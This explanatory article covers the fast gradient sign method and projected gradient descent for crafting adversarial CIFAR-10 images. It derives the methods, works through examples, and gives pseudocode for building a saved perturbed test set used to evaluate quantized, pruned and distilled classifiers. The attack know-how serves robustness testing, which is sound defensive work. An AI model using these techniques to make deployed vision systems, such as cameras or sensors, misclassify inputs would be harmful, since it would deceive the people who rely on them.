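# The fast gradient sign method: making adversarial CIFAR-10 images and using them to test compressed models

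## What the test measures and why compressed models are put through it

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image so that a classifier mislabels it. It shifts every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method, which has since become a routine first test of how a neural network handles tampered inputs. Engineers who compress networks to run on phones, cameras and microcontrollers also use it. They attack both the original network and the compressed one, then compare how many images each still classifies correctly. Many use CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs.

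### The classifier and the attack on it

An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities,

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and the loss measures how badly the probabilities fit the right answer. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Say a ten-class network gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for everything else. The probability of "cat" is then 0.57 and the loss is also about 0.57. If some change to the picture lifts the "dog" logit to 3.5, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.33, the loss rises to 1.11, and the prediction flips to "dog".

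Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights while the images stay fixed. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the input gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, and FGSM uses only the sign of each number in it.

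An adversarial example is an input slightly and deliberately changed to make a model misclassify it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies making such inputs as an "evasion attack", which targets a trained model when it is used, unlike a poisoning attack, which corrupts the model's training.

The size of a change to an image is usually measured by the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The tester caps this at a budget, ε. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so people write budgets in 255ths. Under a budget of 8/255, a pixel value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and every other value in the image can also change by up to 8 at the same time.

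Goodfellow and colleagues justified the smallest budgets by arguing that 8-bit images already discard everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier shouldn't answer differently when every change is smaller than that. This argument doesn't cover 8/255, the customary budget on CIFAR-10, which is justified instead by a judgement about how people would label the altered images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of networks trained to resist attack, adopted thresholds from the literature that should leave every image's true label unchanged. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls 8/255 unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch almost all the images that the leaderboard's standard attack produces at that budget.

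### CIFAR-10

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton assembled CIFAR-10 from a larger collection of tiny images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. There are 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class. Each image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 bytes, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel.

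CIFAR-10 is convenient for this test partly because it is small. The download is about 163 MB and the test images take up about 31 MB, so a laptop can hold the clean set and dozens of attacked copies. The classes also don't overlap (the makers left pickup trucks out of both "automobile" and "truck"). This matters more here than in ordinary benchmarking, because the test relies on the assumption that a small change to the pixels doesn't change the correct answer. And because the classes are equal in size, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores exactly 10%, which is a convenient baseline for the results.

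The other reason to use CIFAR-10 is that researchers in both compression and attacks have settled on it. The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes it as a widely adopted benchmark for image classification. In *Pruning Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Nascimento, Pons and colleagues (2025) call CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the ResNet family of networks standard choices for judging pruning methods. MLPerf Tiny, an industry benchmark for very small devices, includes a CIFAR-10 task. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard at the 8/255 budget alone.

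The drawback of CIFAR-10 is that its images are tiny. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* argues that results at this resolution don't carry over well to larger images, where gradient-based attacks seem to become even easier to detect. For a camera with a 224-pixel input, a CIFAR-10 result is therefore only preliminary.

### Quantization, pruning and distillation

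A compressed model is a version of a network that is smaller or needs less computation to run. The full-precision model is the original network, which uses 32-bit floating-point weights and activations (the values passed from layer to layer).

Quantization stores weights, activations or both with few bits, most often as 8-bit integers. Suppose the weights of a layer run from −0.5 to 0.5. A simple scheme divides that range into steps of 0.5/127, about 0.0039, and replaces each weight with the nearest whole number of steps. A weight of 0.1234 becomes the integer 31, which stands for 0.1220. The layer now takes a quarter of the memory and the chip can use integer arithmetic, but each weight can be off by up to half a step. Post-training quantization rounds a finished model this way without retraining it. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the network trains or fine-tunes,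 so that it learns weights that still work well after rounding. Quantization is often unavoidable on the smallest hardware, because most accelerators for microcontroller-class devices run only quantized networks (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking TinyML*).

Pruning removes parts of a network. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, which allows high compression but needs hardware that can take advantage of the zeros. Structured pruning removes whole filters (the small pattern detectors inside a convolutional layer) or whole layers, and leaves a smaller, ordinary network that runs faster on any chip. Fine-tuning usually follows to recover lost accuracy. Nascimento and colleagues cut about 73% of the arithmetic from a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 while its accuracy rose by 0.19 percentage points; cutting 86% lowered accuracy by 1.36 points. Pruning can also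 be combined with quantization. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites an early pipeline that used both, plus a lossless coding step, to shrink the AlexNet image classifier by a factor of 35.

Distillation trains a new network, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of the original. The engineer runs training images through the original network, records the probabilities it assigns to all the classes, and adjusts the new network until its own probabilities come close. Probabilities of 70% cat, 25% dog and 5% everything else give information about which classes look alike that the label "cat" alone does not. For an attack test, the important difference between distillation and the other methods is in the weights. A quantized or pruned network starts with the original's weights and keeps something close to them, or at least a subset. A distilled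 network has its own weights and often a different layout, so it resembles the original only to the extent that it learned to imitate it.

Some research on compression and adversarial robustness is about compressing the input images, and it doesn't show what happens when an engineer rounds a network's weights. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) left the network unchanged and applied JPEG or similar lossy compression to the images before the attack. They found that the attack then did more damage. On CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM fell from 23.4% to 8.5% when JPEG came first. Earlier work had mostly treated JPEG as a defence and applied it after the attack.

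### Clean, adversarial and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it labels correctly after a particular attack with a particular budget, and the figure means little unless both are stated. Robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues define it, is stricter because an image counts only if the model labels it correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

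Nobody can measure robust accuracy directly on a network of useful size. With whole-number pixel steps and a budget of 8/255, most values can take 17 positions, so a single CIFAR-10 image has on the order of 17^3072 permitted variants, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues point out that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. FGSM checks one of those variants per image. If the model gets that one wrong, the image certainly fails the robust-accuracy standard. If the model gets it right, some other variant may still fool it. Every image that counts towards robust accuracy therefore also counts towards FGSM accuracy, but the reverse doesn't hold:

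robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under FGSM at the same budget.

The same holds for any attack, however strong, and a better attack only lowers the ceiling. (Certification methods prove a floor instead, but Croce and colleagues warn that the floor often lies far below the truth.)

Accuracy under FGSM can be much higher than under projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM-like steps and stays within the budget. Evans and colleagues report a ResNet-18 with 94.98% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 18.72% under FGSM and 0% under PGD, both at a budget of 0.06, or about 15/255. A reader with only the FGSM number would think that nearly a fifth of the images withstand attack, but none withstand PGD. The paper is unclear about how they trained the network for CIFAR-10, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the pattern is common in networks without special training.

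This can make comparisons misleading. Suppose a full-precision network scores 20% under FGSM and its compressed version 30%. If a stronger attack would bring both to zero, the ten-point gap reflects how well one particular step works on each network, not which is harder to fool. Most compression work starts from ordinary networks, where this situation is likely. Networks with real robustness to lose come from adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Bunzel reports current results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks that the leaderboard uses as its standard. The 98 models average 87.5% accuracy on clean images and 53.4% under attack, and the most robust reaches 93.6% and 75.3%. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. Papers commonly call the AutoAttack figure "robust accuracy", though it too is only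 an upper bound on robustness.

### Why attack a compressed model at all

One reason to test a compressed model is that the network in the device differs from the one that somebody checked. NIST notes that validation and testing usually happen before deployment, and compression often comes between the two. Even two versions of the same compressed model can behave differently. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) compared two 8-bit versions of networks that decode brain signals. One was a simulated version, needed to compute gradients, and the other was the native version that runs on the actual inference software. The two are nominally the same model, but they agreed on 95–98% of predictions. The same rate of disagreement on the CIFAR-10 test set would affect 200 to 500 images.

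Compression may also move the decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where the predicted label changes, without visibly affecting clean accuracy. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If the network were linear around an image, the smallest per-pixel change that flips the label would be the margin (the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit) divided by the sum of the absolute values of the margin's gradient. With a margin of 2.0 and a sum of 50, that distance is 0.04, or about 10/255, so an 8/255 attack fails. If rounding cuts the margin to 1.4 and leaves the sum unchanged, the model still labels the clean image correctly, but the distance falls to about 7/255 and the attack succeeds. Rounding can just as well increase margins, and on average the effects may cancel.

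Some evidence suggests that clean accuracy is a poor guide to a compressed model's robustness. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) pruned an adversarially trained ResNet-18, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and found that robustness fell much faster than clean accuracy. Adversarial training had given that network robustness to lose, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to ordinary networks. But it is enough to rule out inferring a compressed model's robustness from its clean accuracy alone.

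Testing before release also matters because a weakness found after shipping may remain for the life of the product. Huckelberry and colleagues list smart doorbells, parking monitors and industrial sensors among the devices that run tiny networks in large numbers, and say that firmware updates are "difficult or impossible" for many embedded systems. Huckelberry and colleagues worry most about reusable physical attacks, such as a sticker on a licence plate that hides a car from a parking camera. FGSM computes a new digital change for each image, so it represents that threat only loosely.

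These security reasons justify some adversarial test of the compressed model, but not FGSM in particular. FGSM's advantages over stronger attacks are nearly all matters of convenience, and the first is that it needs less computation. Testing 20 compressed variants of a network, at different bit widths and pruning levels, on the full 10,000 test images takes 200,000 input gradients with FGSM, one per image per variant, and 4 million with 20-step PGD. Evans and colleagues cite an estimate that AutoAttack takes five to ten times as long as PGD. On CIFAR-10, though, both the FGSM and PGD runs are short. A machine that computes 5,000 input gradients a second would finish the first in 40 seconds and the second in about 13 minutes. The saving is useful in a sweep over hundreds of variants, or when the attack runs after every training epoch, but it hardly justifies leaving PGD out of a final evaluation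 of one or two models.

FGSM is also widely available. Croce and colleagues name seven attack libraries, including Foolbox, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and FGSM is standard in such software. Calling it takes a line or two of code and involves essentially one setting, the budget. PGD also needs a step size and a number of steps, and a bad choice of either makes a model look stronger than it is.

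The last reason to use FGSM is that it allows comparison with earlier papers. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* describes FGSM and PGD as standard benchmarks, and *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) cites a study that tested quantization, pruning and weight clustering on tiny networks against both attacks. Nascimento and colleagues name FGSM as their only adversarial attack and report a 2.5% gain against it for a network with 91% of its arithmetic removed. They also call their pruned models applicable in critical scenarios, but results against a one-step attack are not enough to support that conclusion.

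Comparing error rates also requires checking the units of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues got an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, but they applied it to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Their 0.1 is therefore not a tenth of the ordinary pixel range (about 25/255), and their error rate should not be compared with a modern result at 8/255.

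## How the fast gradient sign method perturbs an image

FGSM turns an image x into an altered image x′ with a single formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct class, J is the loss and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image. The sign function changes every positive entry of the gradient to +1 and every negative entry to −1, and keeps zeros as they are.

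Under an L∞ budget, keeping only the signs of the gradient's entries is the best choice as long as the loss is close to linear, even though the entries' sizes show which pixels affect the loss most.

### Deriving the formula

The attacker wants the change δ that raises the loss the most without moving any pixel value by more than ε. Solving that problem exactly is out of reach for a deep network, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with its linear approximation around x. If g₁, …, gₙ are the entries of the input gradient, then for a small change

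J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The first term on the right doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. Each δᵢ appears in one term and has its own limits, −ε and ε, so the attacker can maximize each term separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is linear in δᵢ, so it is largest at one end of the interval, +ε if gᵢ is positive and −ε if gᵢ is negative. Either way, the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. Together these choices give the FGSM change, δ = ε · sign(g), and under the linear approximation the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

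Every pixel value moves by the full ε, even if its gradient is small, because the L∞ norm measures only the largest change, so moving the other values just as far doesn't increase it. A value with a gradient of 0.001 therefore moves as far as one with a gradient of 10. The exceptions are values whose gradient is exactly zero, which don't change, and values near black or white, which software clips to the valid range. With an ε of 8/255, a value of 250 can rise only to 255.

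### Logistic regression, where the step is exact

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that FGSM is guaranteed to find the best perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the permitted box around the image. A constant gradient direction is also enough, so the guarantee holds for logistic regression, where only the gradient's length changes.

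A logistic regression model separates two classes with one logit, z = w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When the correct label is 1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which rises as z falls. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −(1 − p)w. Since 1 − p is always positive, the gradient's signs are opposite to those of the weights for every input. FGSM therefore changes each input value by ε in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. This lowers z by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), the largest drop possible when each value can change by at most ε.

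A model with three inputs is small enough to attack by hand. This example uses weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), bias b = −0.5 and the input x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), with true label 1 and ε = 0.15. The logit is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, so p is 0.60 and the model correctly predicts class 1.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Original value | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Input gradient | −0.80 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
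| FGSM change | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| New value | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The new logit is 0.70 − 0.55 + 0.225 − 0.5 = −0.125. The probability of class 1 drops to 0.47, so the prediction flips. The shortcut gives the same logit because the weights' absolute values add up to 3.5, and 0.4 − 0.15 × 3.5 = −0.125. Any budget above 0.4/3.5, or about 0.114, would have flipped the prediction.

Direction matters a great deal even with three inputs. Moving each input up or down by exactly 0.15 gives eight combinations, and only the FGSM combination flips the label. The next most damaging one differs only in the direction of the third input, and it leaves the logit at 0.025.

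Even here, the linear approximation underestimates the loss. It predicts a rise from 0.51 to 0.72, but the true value is 0.76 because the loss curves upwards. This error doesn't affect which change is best, so FGSM is still exact. For a model like this, accuracy under FGSM equals robust accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale digits. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the FGSM images at ε = 0.25, and no attack within that budget could have caused more errors.

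The guarantee no longer holds with three or more classes. The input gradient then combines the directions towards each wrong class, weighted by the current probabilities, but the best attack may be to move directly towards one of them. Deep networks add a larger problem because most use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each logit is therefore piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps wherever the image crosses from one piece to the next. How close FGSM comes to the worst perturbation depends on how much the gradient changes within the budget.

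### Why tiny changes add up

Shifting every pixel value by 3% of its range can overturn a confident prediction. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this by the number of inputs. If a linear unit has n weights with an average magnitude of m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the unit's output by εmn. The effect on the output therefore grows with n, even though each input still moves by only ε.

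A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values. With an average weight size of m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the logit moves by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. In a two-class model, that is enough to lower a probability from 72% to 50%. If random noise instead moves each value up or down by ε with equal probability, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the logit is εm√n, or about 0.017 (assuming weights of equal size). That would shift the 72% by about a third of a percentage point. FGSM therefore changes the logit √n times as much as the noise does, or about 55 times as much for CIFAR-10.

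The effect grows in proportion to n only if the average size of the weights stays the same as inputs are added. Engineers usually start training with smaller weights in layers that have more inputs, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and in that case the effect grows only as √n. Having more pixels still helps the attacker, but an image with 50 times as many pixels is not necessarily 50 times as easy to attack.

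Goodfellow and colleagues went on to propose that real networks are vulnerable for the same reason. ReLU and similar units behave in a mostly linear way by design, since that makes networks easier to train, and an attack derived from a linear model ought to damage them too. Their main results on networks without special training were these:

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
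|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. An RBF unit is far from linear because it responds only to inputs near a learned point. The RBF network was the only one whose confidence fell sharply when it was wrong, which fits the linear explanation well. The perturbation budgets were large, though. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range and eight times the budget now customary on CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits.

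"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether random noise could replace the gradient in training. Maxout networks trained on MNIST digits with a random +ε or −ε added to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images. Training on FGSM images instead reduced the error to 17.9%. Random noise has no consistent alignment with the weights, so it rarely gives the network a hard example to learn from.

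### Overshooting, and how PGD avoids it

The derivation assumes that the slope of the loss at the original image stays the same throughout the budget. Suppose an image has a single pixel, changing it by δ produces a loss of 4δ − 4δ², and the budget ε is 1. The slope is 4 − 8δ, which equals 4 at the original image. FGSM therefore moves the pixel by the full budget to δ = 1, where the linear approximation predicts a loss of 4. The actual loss there is 4 − 4 = 0, the same as before the attack. The loss is highest at δ = 0.5, where it equals 1.

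With a budget of 0.5, the same attack would have found the maximum exactly. So a larger budget can weaken FGSM. This couldn't happen to an ideal attack, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. Something similar happens in practice. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used a one-step method closely related to FGSM to attack an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, which has much larger photographs than CIFAR-10 and 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 30.8% at a budget of 2/255, 27.2% at both 4/255 and 8/255, and 29.5% at 16/255. The same three researchers tested FGSM itself in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) and found that accuracy hardly changed between budgets of 2/255 and 32/255. It fell almost to zero at 128/255, but by then people couldn't recognize the pictures either.

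A tester can partly avoid this problem by trying several step lengths up to the budget and counting the attack as successful if any of them makes the model misclassify the image. The FGSM direction doesn't depend on ε, so one gradient is enough for all the lengths, and each additional length requires only one more forward pass.

PGD deals with overshooting more thoroughly by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

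x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x^t, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π, the projection, puts any pixel value that has strayed outside the budget back on its edge. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Start from the original image plus a random change between −ε and ε at each pixel value.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
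4. Clip every value to within ε of its original, and then to the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In the one-pixel example, starting from δ = 0 with α = 0.25, the first step reaches δ = 0.25, where the loss is 0.75. The second reaches δ = 0.5, where the loss is 1 and the slope is zero, so the search stops. With α = 0.2, the search would step from 0.4 to 0.6, where the slope is negative, and then alternate between those two values, with a loss of 0.96 at each. Steps of a fixed length can miss a peak, but only by a fraction of α.

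*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this version standard. Its adversarial training on CIFAR-10 used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, and its hardest test used 20 steps. Seven steps of that size can move a pixel value by 14/255, for example from 6/255 below its original value to 8/255 above it. An older version, the basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in the physical-world paper, has no random start. They set α to 1/255 and, with ε counted in 255ths, took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, or ten steps at 8/255.

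PGD can still get stuck at a minor peak of the loss. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients won't find much better perturbations, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture also depends on the gradient being informative. PGD uses the same kind of gradient as FGSM, so a network that hides or scrambles it can defeat both.

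### Variants of the single step

The targeted version pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class t. The attacker lowers the loss for that class, so the sign is reversed:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

Kurakin and colleagues often took t to be the class that the network considers least likely, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may cause only uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. They considered untargeted attacks sufficient for CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes. The minus sign in the targeted formula can cause bugs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives this formula but calls it simply "fast gradient sign", and anyone who copies it and uses the true label as t will make the images easier to classify. If accuracy rises after an attack, the sign is one of the first things to check.

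The L2 version limits the ordinary Euclidean length of the change instead of its largest entry:

x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)‖₂

Under this limit, changing one pixel more leaves less room to change the others, so it is better to make larger changes where the gradient is large. In the three-input example, the shortest change that brings the logit to zero is (−0.152, +0.076, −0.038), which is proportional to the weights and has a Euclidean length of 0.175. The smallest L∞ change that does the same moves each input by 0.114 and has a Euclidean length of 0.198. Limits in the two norms are not interchangeable. An L∞ change of 8/255 at all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so an attack with ε = 0.5 in L2 may be much milder than one with ε = 8/255 in L∞.

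Random-start versions take the gradient at a point near the image instead of at the image itself. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, proposed R+FGSM, which spends part of the budget on a random hop:

x* = x + α · sign(r), where r is random Gaussian noise

x′ = x* + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x*, y))

The two parts can't add up to more than ε at any pixel, and the attack still needs only one gradient. A later version draws the starting change η uniformly from the whole box, takes a step of size α and clips the total to the budget:

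δ = Π( η + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x + η, y)) )

Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied FGSM with a random start as a fast way to do adversarial training, for which its inventors recommended a step size of α = 1.25ε. They showed that the random start makes the perturbation shorter on average. At ε = 8/255, its typical Euclidean length matches that of plain FGSM with a step size of about 7/255. Training with plain FGSM at that smaller step size gave almost the same robustness as training with the random start (45.35% against 45.60% under a strong PGD attack). They concluded that most of the benefit comes from the shorter perturbation, for which the linear approximation is more accurate, rather than from the randomness.

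Another variant replaces the true label y with the model's own prediction, which matters for networks trained on FGSM images. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues found that such a network correctly classified 76.6% of clean ImageNet photographs and 88.7% of the FGSM versions at 8/255. The FGSM versions were computed from the true label, and the network had apparently learned to infer the label from the pattern of the change. They called this label leaking and advised against testing robustness with one-step attacks that use the true label. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks in their experiments. A network that wasn't trained on FGSM images, compressed or not, has had no chance to learn the pattern.

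All of these can be applied iteratively. For example, repeating the targeted step towards the least likely class fooled the ImageNet network on more than 99% of images.

### How the linear explanation has held up

Logistic regression has adversarial examples, so linear behaviour is enough to produce them. It is harder to establish whether linearity is the main reason deep networks have them. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that this hypothesis "appears to be true". Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier argued that different networks misclassify the same adversarial examples because they all resemble the same linear classifier. When a deep maxout network and a shallow softmax classifier both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, against 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linearity was a major cause of the shared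 mistakes but couldn't account for all of them.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues showed that the linear approximation becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows. At small budgets, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to produce results close to PGD's. But they also found adversarial perturbations that point against the gradient, which fool the network even though a linear approximation would predict that they lower the loss. The perturbations also became less aligned with the gradient as they grew larger.

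Tramèr and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations on a standard Inception v3 network. The average was 0.13, where 1 would mean that the two pointed in the same direction. If both attacks changed every pixel value by the full budget, they would have changed 56.5% of the values in the same direction, compared with 50% by chance. Over hundreds of thousands of values, that difference is far larger than chance would produce, so the two attacks do have something in common. But for most of the perturbation, the gradient at the original image was a poor predictor of the iterative attack's result.

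The random-start results from Tramèr and colleagues are perhaps the clearest evidence against a purely linear view of the loss. They gave half the perturbation budget to a random step before the gradient step. If the loss were linear, the gradient step would undo the random step at about half the pixel values and complete the move at the other half, so the attack would lose about half its effect. Instead, the attack became stronger, raising the error rate of the standard Inception v3 from 69.6% to 80.0% with a budget of 16/256 and the least likely class as the target. Tramèr and colleagues inferred that the loss is generally less smooth right next to the images than a short distance away. Their networks and images were much larger than those used with CIFAR-10, so the numbers may not carry over.

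How linear a network is also depends on its training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this on CIFAR-10 by comparing the gradient at each test image with the gradient at a random point in the box around it. They trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM images at 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the data, the two gradients abruptly stopped being aligned. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero. The network's loss had become so curved around the images that the FGSM step was no longer an effective attack, although adversarial examples were just as easy to find. They reproduced this failure in a network with a single convolutional layer, where one filter was enough to cause it, so strong local curvature doesn't require a deep or very large network.

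Other researchers have looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data instead. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists several proposals. One is that adversarial examples lie in regions where natural images almost never occur, so training has little influence on what the network does there. Another is that adversarial examples arise because networks memorize their training images. Others are that networks rely on surface statistics of the images, or on "non-robust features", which are patterns that help predict the label in the dataset but that a small change can overturn. These explanations don't rule out linearity, since a network could respond to a fragile pattern in a nearly linear way. Wiyatno and colleagues considered the question open in 2019.

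The linear assumption matters to a tester mainly when FGSM fails to fool a network, because the loss may just be too curved for one step to find a harmful change.

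## Building the adversarial test set from CIFAR-10

The FGSM formula takes one line of code, and most faults in an FGSM test come from the surrounding code that scales the pixels, sets the network's mode and writes the images to disk. Computing the attacked images once, saving them and checking the files is therefore better than recomputing the attack in every experiment. The pseudocode below does this for the whole CIFAR-10 test set, and the steps are the same whichever model supplies the gradient. Budgets are given in levels, which are steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, so k = 8 means ε = 8/255.

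```
model = network with normalization as its first layer
switch model to evaluation mode
for each batch of test images X (whole numbers 0 to 255)
        and true labels y, in file order:
    x = X / 255
    loss = sum of cross_entropy(model(x), y)
    s = sign(gradient of loss with respect to x)   # -1, 0 or +1
    for k in 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16:
        x_adv = clip(x + (k / 255) * s, 0, 1)
        append round(255 * x_adv) to file k as 8-bit integers
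reload each file, compare it with the originals, classify it
```

### From the image file to the sign

Dividing the stored bytes by 255 puts every value between 0 and 1. The loader must keep the images in a fixed order and leave out the random crops and flips that CIFAR-10 training code usually adds. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), PyTorch's official FGSM tutorial, shuffles the test images, which does no harm there because the code only counts correct answers. In a saved set, however, each image number has to refer to the same photograph in every file.

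Most CIFAR-10 networks take inputs normalized by subtracting the colour channel's mean from each pixel value and dividing by the channel's standard deviation. If the model's first layer does this, the attack can be applied to ordinary pixel values and ε keeps its usual meaning. Kim, in *Adversarial-Attacks-PyTorch*, the introduction to the Torchattacks library, tells users to build normalization into the model this way because the library's attacks don't undo it. Inkawhich's tutorial code instead computes the gradient at the normalized image, converts the image back to the 0–1 range, adds the change, clips and normalizes again. This method has more steps to forget but gives the same result, because the two gradients differ only by a positive factor (the standard deviation) and so have the same signs.

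Evaluation mode matters because dropout and batch normalization layers behave differently in training mode. Dropout layers switch off random units. Batch normalization layers rescale their inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch, so an image's logits depend on the other images in the batch. They also update their stored averages at every forward pass, so the attack slowly changes the model being tested. Evans and colleagues computed their gradients with batch normalization statistics frozen, as they are in evaluation mode.

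The loss function should receive logits. Torchattacks applies cross-entropy directly to the model's outputs, so if a network ends in its own softmax layer, its scores go through softmax twice. With ten classes, the loss then never drops below 1.46, even on images that the network classifies correctly with full confidence. Summing the loss over the batch is slightly safer than averaging it. Averaging divides every gradient by the batch size, which affects the signs only if the program uses 16-bit numbers and the smallest gradients round to zero.

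The attack can raise the loss for either the true label or the label that the model predicts. These are the same when the model classifies the image correctly, so the choice matters only for images that it misclassifies. Raising the loss for a wrong prediction can push the image into its correct class and increase the measured accuracy. The true label is therefore the better default for an ordinary network, though label leaking is a reason to consider the predicted label for a network trained on FGSM images.

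### Which images and which budgets

Some testers attack every test image, while others attack only those the model already classifies correctly. Suppose the original network classifies 9,400 of the 10,000 clean images correctly and still gets 1,900 of those right after the attack. A compressed version gets 9,100 right before the attack and 1,880 of those right after it. The original does better as a share of all images, with 19.0% against 18.8%, but the compressed version does better as a share of the images each model first classified correctly, with 20.7% against 20.2%. Both calculations are valid, but readers can't tell which model did better if a paper doesn't give the denominator.

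Inkawhich skips the images that the network misclassifies before the attack, counts them as failures and divides the number still classified correctly after the attack by the full 10,000. This fits the definition of robust accuracy, because the unmodified image is one of the variants within the perturbation budget. For a saved set, the most flexible choice is to attack and store all 10,000 images and record whether the source model classified each clean image correctly. Anyone can then compute a model's accuracy on all the images or only on those the source model originally got right.

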